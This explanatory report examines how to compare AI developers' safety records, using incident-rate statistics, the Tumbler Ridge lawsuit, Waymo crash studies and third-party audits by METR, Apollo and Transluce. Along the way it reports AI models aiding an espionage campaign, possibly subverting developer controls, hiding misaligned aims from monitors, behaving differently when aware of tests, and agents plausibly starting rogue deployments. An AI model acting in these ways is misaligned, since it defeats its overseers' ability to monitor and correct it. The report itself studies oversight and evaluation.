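Suppose a developer called Birch has 1.2 billion users and another, called Cedar, has 30 million. In one year, outsiders link 10 serious incidents to Birch's chatbot and 2 to Cedar's.

Birch: 10 / 1.2 billion = 0.83 incidents per 100 million users

Cedar: 2 / 30 million = 6.7 incidents per 100 million users

Cedar has a fifth of the incidents and eight times the rate.

The eightfold difference could be due entirely to chance. With only 12 incidents in total, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from about 0.9 to 38. The number of users is also a crude measure of exposure. If Cedar's customers are programmers who each have ten times as many conversations as Birch's users, Cedar's rate per conversation is 20% lower than Birch's.

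### Correcting for what nobody reported

An incident becomes public only if someone notices it, connects it with the product and discloses it. If an evaluator can estimate the share of incidents that get this far, the correction is:

estimated rate = known incidents / (exposure × share of incidents that become known)

The table applies different shares to the same 10 and 2 known incidents.

| Share known, Birch | Share known, Cedar | Birch's rate per 100 million users | Cedar's rate per 100 million users | Cedar's rate compared with Birch's |
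|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 1.7 | 13.3 | 8 times |
| 50% | 10% | 1.7 | 66.7 | 40 times |
| 12.5% | 100% | 6.7 | 6.7 | Equal |
| 5% | 80% | 16.7 | 8.3 | Half |

The ranking reverses when Birch's share is less than one-eighth of Cedar's. That could happen if Birch settles complaints quietly while Cedar publishes everything it finds. But journalists pay more attention to famous companies, which would make Birch's share larger than Cedar's and the true gap wider than eightfold. An evaluator needs to know which effect is stronger to rank the two companies.

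An evaluator can estimate the share of incidents missing from a developer's list by comparing it with an independent list. Suppose a developer finds 40 scams that used its chatbot, the police separately find 30, and 12 are on both lists. The developer found 12 of the police's 30, or 40%, so its own 40 scams are probably about 40% of a total of 100. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way. The method assumes that scams on one list are no more likely than others to be on the second. But large scams are easier for everyone to find, which increases the overlap between the lists, so the true total is probably above 100.

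### Developers that look harder find more

Anthropic's discovery that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude for espionage shows why a disclosed incident is ambiguous evidence. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) estimates that the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation and notifying affected organisations.

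Claude helped a group of attackers with real break-ins before Anthropic stopped them, which was a serious failure. But a rival whose model had helped a similar group might have a clean record if it had never noticed. Anthropic acknowledges that it can see only how people use Claude, yet it suggests that the case probably reflects how other leading models behave. That is plausible, but also convenient for Anthropic, since the attackers used its model.

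The disclosure is therefore evidence both that Claude's safeguards failed and that Anthropic's monitoring can find at least some sophisticated misuse. It is very weak evidence that Claude is more dangerous than its competitors.

Later disclosures don't show how often misuse occurs either, though they do show what attackers are trying. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in seven areas that include fraud, surveillance and biological misuse. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases and said they "aren't typical misuse", according to an Associated Press story carried by WDBO.

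Anthropic has also analysed 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It found them through automated safeguards and its own investigations, so the total depends on how much misuse it detected as well as how much occurred.

### Tumbler Ridge

Detecting a dangerous user reduces harm only if the developer then responds effectively. OpenAI flagged and banned the Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025 but did not alert the police. Moon (2026) reports in *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting* that the province sued the company in September 2026 for failing to notify the authorities.

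British Columbia alleges that members of OpenAI's safety team recommended contacting the police and that Sam Altman and other leaders overruled them. Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), which retells a report in the Guardian, traces this allegation to whistleblowers who spoke to the Wall Street Journal. Survivors who filed separate suits allege that OpenAI made a "conscious decision" not to warn the authorities, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026).

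OpenAI says its reviewers did not see "credible and imminent planning", which is its threshold for going to the police, according to EconoTimes' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen's Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). The lawsuit's allegations remain unproven.

If the province is right, a crucial failure was OpenAI's response to a warning it already had, and no test of ChatGPT's answers would have revealed it. ChatGPT's answers are also in dispute. Kitson's *OpenAI faces lawsuit after Tumbler Ridge shooter uses ChatGPT for tactical advice* (2026) reports that the shooter allegedly got tactical advice from ChatGPT. CBS News' *How ChatGPT helped fuel the Tumbler Ridge shooter's violent fantasies* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs in an amended lawsuit allege ChatGPT helped with a weapon part and generated mass shooting scenarios.

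The case therefore raises two causal questions. The incident database's editors would ask whether the attack would have happened in much the same way without ChatGPT. The other question is whether it would have happened if OpenAI had called the police. The answers could differ, so an evaluator should separately record the model's replies, the detection of the user and the company's response.

To judge whether OpenAI's threshold was reasonable, an outsider would also need to know how many other users it had flagged for talking about violence. If it had flagged 10,000 and two of them later attacked someone, reporting every flagged user would have sent the police 5,000 reports for each attacker. The right threshold would depend on how well reviewers could tell those two from the rest, and on how much users' privacy should count.

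A developer that never reviewed conversations would have had no flagged account to be sued over. Counting Tumbler Ridge against OpenAI without checking how its rivals monitor their users could therefore favour the company that monitors its users least.

### The evidence from driverless cars

Researchers can compare driverless cars with human drivers much more reliably, because both have crash records and estimates of miles driven. The best recent independent study is *Rise of the machines* (2026), by Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by car insurers. Waymo, which runs the driverless taxis, publishes its own regularly updated comparison. This extends the method of *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed study by Waymo researchers that covered 56.7 million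 miles. Waymo also studied insurance claims with Swiss Re, a company that insures insurers. Engadget's *Waymo's driverless cars are apparently an insurance company's dream* describes the partnership as unpaid.

| Study | Waymo's driverless miles | Comparator | Result for Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teoh and colleagues | 50 million, 2021–2024 | Police-reported crashes of human drivers in the same urban areas | 68% fewer crashes serious enough to report to police |
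| Waymo | 271.3 million, to June 2026 | Human crash rates, adjusted for where Waymo's cars drive | 82% fewer crashes with any injury, 95% fewer with a serious injury or death |
| Waymo and Swiss Re | 25.3 million | Human drivers' insurance claims, over 200 billion miles | 88% fewer property damage claims, 92% fewer injury claims |

Teoh and colleagues counted 64 Waymo crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. In Waymo's own data, its cars had 3 crashes with a serious injury or death, while average human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance.

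Crash records for driverless cars and human drivers are hard to compare because driverless car companies had to report even trivial contact, while people fail to report about half of all crashes to the police. Teoh and colleagues therefore read the companies' accounts of 736 crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one. They excluded 78% as too minor. These judgements are subjective, but Waymo's crash rate would equal that of human drivers only if they had wrongly excluded about 140 of its crashes.

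Waymo adjusts the injury crash rate for human drivers upwards because it assumes that police records miss 32% of injury crashes. Without this adjustment, Waymo's injury crash rate would still be about 74% lower than the human rate.

The companies also write the accounts that researchers read, and their wording can affect the results. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, had a language model classify these accounts. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact indicated that the driverless car had hit the other vehicle, but the model classified only 7 of them that way from the written account. Using the points of contact, Jang still found that driverless cars were about eight times as likely to be hit from behind as to hit another vehicle from behind, while for human drivers the two were equally common.

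The choice of human benchmark matters most in San Francisco. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), IIHS reports that Waymo's crash rate there is only 35% lower than human drivers', while Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes. The two figures count different crashes. IIHS's human benchmark also covers the wider urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo's gives more weight to the busy districts where its cars drive and people crash more often. Streetsblog NYC (2026) suggests that IIHS's lower figure may also reflect inconsistencies in which crashes count as police-reportable. Waymo does better than human drivers in San Francisco on both figures, but the size of its advantage is uncertain.

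Empty cars are another complication. Nobody was inside 31 of the 64 Waymo cars that Teoh and colleagues counted, so fewer people were there to be hurt. Among fairly serious crashes, Jang found that someone was hurt in 28% of those involving driverless cars and 66% of those involving human drivers. The driverless figure rose to 44% when Jang left out empty cars, so they explain about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that its airbags inflate whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes with an inflated airbag in any vehicle are also 82% less common. This suggests that the cars really do have fewer serious crashes.

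Streetsblog NYC objects that the average human driver is too low a standard. That average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, as Teoh and colleagues acknowledge. The insurance study partly addresses this by also comparing Waymo with drivers of cars from 2018 to 2021, which have better safety features. Waymo still had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims. But some people drive newer cars drunk too, and nobody has reliable figures for how many miles sober, attentive people drive.

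The three studies have different weaknesses but all find a large difference, so Waymo's cars very likely injure fewer people per mile than average drivers in these cities. The studies don't cover snow or motorways, and Waymo says it hasn't driven enough miles for a statistically reliable result on deaths alone. The results would not apply to another company's cars.

### What the reporting rules provide

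Since 2021 the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, has required companies to report crashes in which an automated driving system was on within 30 seconds of impact. Every company fills in the same form, which records the worst injury and whether an airbag inflated. Police records and government estimates of miles driven provide the comparison with human drivers.

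These rules leave a large gap because no national rule requires companies to report how many miles their cars drive. Teoh and colleagues judged that 89 crashes involving Waymo's cars were serious enough to report to police, as were 50 involving cars from Cruise, a competitor that has since closed. They could not tell which company's cars were safer because only Waymo had published the necessary mileage.

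Chatbot developers have no comparable duty to report every harm above a common threshold, or to publish how much people use their products for each purpose. State laws now require large developers to report some critical safety incidents, but these reports can't be used to calculate an incident rate without data on use. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists evaluating safeguards and estimating insurance risks among the uses of incident reports. Both would be much easier with a reliable measure of how much people use the products.

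Without a direct measure of exposure, researchers have to use rough substitutes. To study deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio of real people), Abraham and colleagues estimated exposure from how many users had bookmarked eight software projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Those bookmarks may show when deepfake tools became popular, but not how many deepfakes people made.

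Chatbot harms are also harder to notice than crashes. A crash usually damages a car, and often another driver wants compensation, but the victim of a scam rarely learns that a chatbot was involved.

### Which comparisons the record can support

The public record of incidents is not enough to rank OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI by how much harm their chatbots do per conversation. Even a complete list of published incidents would lack comparable figures for how much people use each chatbot and what share of incidents each company finds and discloses. A year without known incidents is also weak evidence that a small developer's product is safe, since few people may be using it or looking for problems.

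The record can disprove a specific claim by showing that a particular failure happened. If a developer says its product cannot make sexualised images of real people, one authenticated image refutes the claim. Grok's millions of images support a stronger conclusion than one bad answer would, because they show that its safeguards failed repeatedly over several days. They don't show how Grok compares with its rivals at preventing fraud or cyberattacks.

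Evaluators can also compare how companies handled similar incidents, including who noticed first, how long the company took to act and whether it told the victims. Anthropic detected the espionage campaign itself, whereas California alleges that Hugging Face had to tell OpenAI that OpenAI's agents had broken in. If that is true, it is weak evidence that Anthropic's monitoring was better, because the two incidents were very different and the comparison includes only one per company.

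A very large difference in known incident rates could still be informative. If two chatbots had similar users but one had 100 times as many known incidents of the same kind of harm per conversation, the share of incidents that became known would have to differ a hundredfold for the true rates to be equal. An evaluator who publishes such a comparison should state how large the difference in those shares would have to be, so that readers can judge whether it is plausible.

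## Commissioning or reading a third-party audit

Developers hold most of the figures missing from the public incident record, such as how much people use each product and how many failures their own staff have found. Third-party auditors can check a developer's claims against some of this private evidence. But "independently audited" can describe anything from a few weeks of reading documents to months of work in the developer's offices.

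A hospital reading an audit should ask which claim the auditor examined, what the auditor could see, how long the work took, who paid, who could block publication, and who has to act on the findings. A regulator commissioning an audit should settle the same points before the work starts.

### What each answer does to the weight of an audit

An audit is evidence only about the claim it examined. METR's reviews of Anthropic mostly concern catastrophes, such as a model sabotaging the company that built it, so they provide little evidence about whether Claude gives sound medical advice. The claim also has to be specific enough for evidence to disprove it. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes four claims that Apollo Research is due to examine at OpenAI. A single clear case in OpenAI's records would disprove one of them, that models have not attempted "subversion"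 (covert action against their developer's intentions) during internal use.

An auditor's access determines which problems they could have found. Testing the model without safeguards shows what people could do with it if the safeguards failed. The model's written reasoning helps an auditor tell a mistake from deception. Internal documents let an auditor compare the developer's private assessment with the public one. Employees can mention problems that the auditor did not know to ask about.

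Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), such tests could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. With deeper access, METR has tested the systems that OpenAI and Anthropic use to monitor their internal agents. Testing only the finished model would not cover those systems.

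An audit's length matters most when the auditor finds nothing. Suppose serious misconduct occurs in 1 of every 2,000 agent sessions and an auditor can read 500 sessions a week. The auditor has a 39% chance of seeing at least one case in two weeks and a 78% chance in six. Finding nothing in two weeks is therefore weak evidence that serious misconduct is absent. Even one confirmed case is strong evidence that it occurs, however quickly the auditor found it.

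An auditor who relies on the developer for income has a reason to soften bad news. Unpaid auditors can have a similar reason if they rely on the developer for access.

A developer that can veto publication can allow only favourable audits, much as it can publish only the safety tests its model passed. A right to redact does less damage, because the auditor's conclusion is still published even if readers cannot check the evidence for it. It helps readers if the report states whether the developer removed anything and whether the conclusion depended on the removed material. If the auditor had no right to say this, readers cannot infer anything from the absence of such a statement.

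A correct finding lowers risk only if someone acts on it. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that outside evaluations "may not amount to much" if developers give the findings little weight in their decisions. A customer should also check whether the developer has changed the product since the audit.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage. Sabotage here means harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe.

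METR read an unredacted version of the report, a draft of Anthropic's internal review of it, and samples of data from the company's alignment tests. It also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, for example that nobody had trained the model to hide a dangerous ability. To check the answers, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen them. It had completed only one interview by the time it published, and that employee's account was broadly consistent with Anthropic's answers.

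Anthropic first told METR that training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure matters because a model that loses reward for writing down bad intentions may learn to leave them out of its reasoning and act on them anyway. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Anthropic may well have given its first answer in good faith, so an audit can be useful even when the developer is honest.

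METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low. Its main objection was that Opus 4 might conceal misaligned aims by habit, without reasoning a monitor could read. It also thought Anthropic had been too confident that evaluation awareness was not distorting its tests.

An early draft of METR's review of Anthropic's report listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues. The published version listed 9 and 3, largely because Anthropic had fixed many of the original issues. The fixes improved the report, but readers saw Anthropic's argument only after METR had helped repair it. In 2026 METR began publishing two reviews, one of the report as first received and one of the corrected version. It recommends reading the first, which is more useful for judging how well a developer reasons without help.

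In March 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. It again agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but found several of the supporting claims weak. It thought the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the alignment assessment, and it knew of some mild misbehaviour that the assessment had missed. METR added that it was confident partly because the public had already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident.

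METR's review, published in May 2026, was harsher. It concerned the risk that Opus 4.6 could automate research, including AI research, and so speed up dangerous technology. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a resulting catastrophe was very low, but thought Anthropic's evidence was not enough to show this.

### When the conclusion is right and the argument is weak

Anthropic's case rested mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff, because the model had done too well on most of the relevant tests for them to be informative. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* lists several problems with the survey:

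- The lowest probability that staff could choose was "less than 50%". If all 16 had thought the chance was 40%, they would all have ticked that box, yet nobody would call 40% very low.
- Five people first gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify what they meant, but not the people whose answers implied low risk, so the follow-up was much more likely to lower the estimates than to raise them.
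- Anthropic then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. One of the five had never directly said so.
- The survey's title and wording may have nudged staff towards answers that would rule the danger out.

METR also objected to the reasoning, because a model that can't fully automate AI research might still do all the experiments and engineering while people choose the direction, and that could speed up progress enormously.

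METR accepted the conclusion because of evidence from outside Anthropic's report. The model had not seemed capable enough in METR's own tests, and months of public use had produced no credible report of it automating a dangerous field of science.

Some invented numbers show how much more that outside evidence could contribute than the survey. Suppose a reader starts with a 10% probability that the model can automate research. Suppose also that a model with that ability would produce the same survey result 60% of the time, and a model without it 95% of the time. The survey then lowers the probability to 6.6%. Now suppose that months of use would pass without a credible report 5% of the time if the model had the ability, and 98% of the time if it didn't. That lowers the probability to about 0.4%, so the reader ends up agreeing with Anthropic mainly because of the outside evidence.

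A weak safety argument matters even if the model turns out to be safe, because the developer has to decide whether to release the model before months of public use can confirm that. A developer that reached the right conclusion from a poor survey could reach the wrong one by using the same survey on a more capable model.

METR's objection about partial automation became important within months. METR's November 2026 *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* covered the company's August report. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

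METR could also compare the public and private versions of that report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the company's central estimate was just below 2, and it thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. The public statement was consistent with the private estimate but sounded more certain, which readers of the public report alone could not have noticed.

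Anthropic had a general veto over the May review but did not use it, and it made no redactions. Its decision to allow such a critical review is mildly reassuring about the company, but less so about the arrangement. If Anthropic had blocked the review, readers might never have known what METR thought. METR has said it wants to limit developers to redactions in future.

### The Frontier Risk Report and the right to leave

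Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' full reasoning, for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May. They also supplied private information on how they used and monitored AI internally. METR examined whether AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the companies' agents plausibly could have started small ones but could not have made them highly robust.

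METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies approved which private information METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report, which the companies had no right to approve. They saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments. METR considers these terms better than earlier ones, under which it had to submit some reports for approval.

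Any company in METR's pilot could leave without public notice before it approved the release of its information, so readers cannot tell whether a fifth company took part and withdrew. Suppose ten companies joined a pilot on these terms, the auditor found serious problems at five, and three of those five left. Readers would see problems at two of the remaining seven, or 29%, when the true share was 50%.

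The companies could also redact or anonymise information about themselves, and METR mentioned this only where it judged the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions. METR acknowledges that its need for good relationships with the companies affected its choices. It set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions and left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies, so the report is little help to a customer choosing between them. METR stands by its conclusions, and its openness about these pressures helps readers account for them.

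### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators access much like an employee's, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had begun work with this access. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

Syzov (2026) says in a Ukrainian report on the terms that the six METR staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk team. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and details of how it builds its models. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

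METR's most detailed published work at Anthropic, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), ran under looser terms that let the company redact any non-public information. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on tasks with clear instructions and gradable results. Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions but redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative.

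Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and held about fifteen interviews. Brinsa adds that METR worked from records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check but argued that the redacted details could help other developers go faster.

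McCandlish's explanation is plausible, since a list of what speeds up AI research would be useful to a competitor. But readers can't check it, because Anthropic removed the evidence for it. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can at least see where they are relying on METR's judgement.

OpenAI announced its own programme in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), with four organisations:

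- Apollo Research planned to send six people for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert the controls on them.
- METR is due to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a kind of training in which a model learns from rewards, and to assess OpenAI's monitoring again.
- Transluce is reviewing the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models as they work, is helping OpenAI monitor and debug its training.

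Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but customers should not treat it as an audit.

The terms of these arrangements differ more than the shared label "embedded" suggests.

| Arrangement | Scale | What the developer can block | What the auditor can disclose about it |
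|---|---|---|---|
| METR's Frontier Risk Report | Four companies, one-month window | Any private information, and the company's whole part in the pilot | Redactions that METR thought highly relevant |
| METR's November assessment of Anthropic | Eleven weeks, about 2.5 full-time staff | Any non-public information | Whether redactions affected the findings |
| METR at Anthropic, October terms | Six staff, ongoing | Information in narrow, preset categories | Whether METR thinks a redaction was justified |
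| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff, four months | Confidential information, and unconfirmed information from employees | Limits on the work, and refusals to confirm |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models | Requests for access that OpenAI declined |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will give its complete findings, including those the public cannot see, to a safety committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation. The committee has some authority over the company, but the published terms don't require it to act on the findings.

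Apollo may publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This rule protects OpenAI from gossip and misunderstandings, but it also gives OpenAI some control over the kind of evidence that an outsider goes on site to find. Apollo can report when OpenAI refuses to confirm something, which should discourage OpenAI from refusing too often.

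Critics told NPR that the programme fell far short of Altman's promise (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said the assessors have narrow assignments and cannot read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Von Arx added that only two of the four groups seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with someone the company has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

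*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Security researchers commonly give companies this time, since publishing an unfixed flaw helps attackers. Readers should check whether the published result describes the product before or after the fix, because only a result from before the fix shows how well the developer's own checks worked.

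### The dispute over Apollo's access

In early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said publicly that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo". He also said the company was disappointed by an attempt to influence its decision while discussions continued. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) quotes both statements.

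Apollo Research announced the project in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), which described an assessment of models "throughout training, evaluations, and internal deployment". OpenAI promised "selected" models and records for a first stage in its own announcement. Both companies may be describing the same offer accurately, because "selected" could cover almost any amount of material and Chen spoke only of initial access. An outsider would need the written agreement and a list of what Apollo asked for and received to settle who is right.

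If Meinke's description is accurate and the scope does not widen, Apollo could test whether that part of training rewarded subversion. It could not establish that models had never attempted subversion during internal use, because that evidence is in the records of the company's working agents. Nightingale similarly argued in a memo that the access was insufficient to assess the claims Apollo had set out to examine. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo had already said the pilot's terms fell below its standard for a credible embedded evaluation.

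OpenAI deserves some credit for outsiders knowing about the dispute, since it had agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the limits on its work. A company that withdrew from METR's spring pilot could have done so without any public disagreement.

### Whether developers act on the findings

The largest study of what happens after outside evaluations is the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (Casper, Singh and colleagues, 2026). It covers 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. Casper and colleagues identified 1,120 separate findings about leading models and classified 211 as adverse, meaning that each concerned an identifiable model or developer and might be a credible safety hazard under developers' own frameworks.

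They then looked for responses to 179 findings that met their criteria for significant risk. For 154 of these (86%), they found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly documented. A response counted only if it was a definite measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and the company explicitly linked it to the finding.

This does not mean that developers ignored 86% of the problems. If a company fixes a flaw and publishes nothing, or describes the fix without crediting the evaluator, the public record looks the same as if it had done nothing. The study measures a product of two shares:

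share with a documented response = share fixed × share of fixes that the company documents and credits

Companies documented fixes for 25 of the 179 problems, or 14%. They could have fixed only 14% of the problems and documented every fix, fixed half and documented 28% of those fixes, or fixed everything and documented 14%. A company can have good reasons to say nothing, such as not wanting to draw attackers to a flaw that remains in older versions. It may also have disagreed that the finding mattered.

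Casper and colleagues conclude that there is limited public evidence that developers consistently respond to audit findings. This is a serious problem for customers, who cannot tell whether a developer has fixed a reported failure. Evaluators could reduce this uncertainty by repeating the original test on later versions to see whether the failure remains. If it is gone, the product has improved on that test, whether or not the audit led to the change.

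The study found even fewer responses from governments. Policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one of those cases involved binding action.

OpenAI and METR had a more transparent exchange in 2025 over gpt-oss, a model whose weights OpenAI made public. METR reviewed OpenAI's method for finding out how dangerous the model could become if someone retrained it to do harm. OpenAI adopted 8 of METR's 17 recommendations, including 5 of the 6 most urgent (METR, 2025), and explained its choices in the document it published with the model. Most of the recommendations were about better testing, and OpenAI did not adopt the only one about reducing the risk itself. A developer can therefore be responsive to an auditor while changing little in its product.

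### What the law requires

Voluntary audits depend on the developer's continued goodwill, and legal duties to accept outside scrutiny are only beginning to replace them.

| Rules | In effect | Main duties | Must outsiders examine the developer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers, report critical safety incidents within 15 days | No, but large developers must disclose how far they used outside evaluators |
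| New York's RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | No |
| Illinois' SB 315 | From the start of 2027 | Similar to California's and New York's | Yes, every year from 2028 |
| EU Code of Practice | Published July 2025 | Assess and reduce severe risks, report serious incidents | Usually, for developers that sign its safety chapter |

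The New York law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. The European code is voluntary, but signing it gives a developer a recognised way to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission has been able to enforce the Act against developers of general-purpose models since August 2026. Signatories can skip the outside evaluation if their model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they have searched for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one.

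An American customer choosing a supplier in 2027 will therefore still depend mostly on voluntary audits. The reporting duties will help by limiting a developer's freedom to keep a serious incident secret, but they don't give outsiders the right to look for incidents the developer has missed.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic and OpenAI have both joined, has the earliest deadline. Signatories have until 31 December 2026 to hire the independent auditors or evaluators they pledged to work with. OpenAI says its four embedded assessments fulfil its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz finds this plausible but thinks the programme falls short of Altman's promise of employee-like access. A company can therefore meet the deadline with an audit too narrow to support any broad claim about its safety.

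### Who should pay the auditor

The case for having developers pay for audits is strong. They profit from the products and create the risks, so it seems unfair to leave the bill to charities or taxpayers. Payment would also fund more scrutiny. METR took no payment from Anthropic and had two and a half full-time people, which is very few to examine a company with thousands of employees. Companies already pay for audits of their own accounts, and investors still find those audits useful.

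An auditor who wants next year's contract has a reason to please the developer, and a developer can shop around for a lenient auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) tested this problem in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. The auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true levels were higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. The auditors' reports became more truthful, and those factories then polluted less.

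The researchers made these changes together, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the funding source from the effects of random assignment and rechecking. AI audits are also harder to recheck than chimney readings. But the result is good evidence that an auditor whom the client chooses and pays can mislead the public, and that changing the arrangement can reduce harm as well as improve audit reports.

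An auditor that refuses payment can still depend on the developer. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models for the assessment, and OpenAI covers Transluce's computing costs. More importantly, these groups could not do such work without the developers' permission. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not, because it has too few staff and only the authority that Anthropic chooses to give it. Gyges also points to METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to step aside.

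METR's record suggests that it can be useful despite these ties. It rejected Anthropic's argument about automated research even though the company could have vetoed the review, and it announced that Anthropic had redacted most of the best evidence in November. But readers cannot tell from published criticism how much an auditor has held back, and METR admits that its relationships with companies affected what it included in the Frontier Risk Report.

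Governments could charge developers a fee and let a regulator choose the auditors. The fee would pay for a larger staff without letting developers control who gets the work. The auditors would still need a legal right of access, because otherwise a developer could withhold information from an audit it didn't want. A hospital can pay for its own audit, but only the developer can open the records, so the hospital should make access a condition of buying the product.
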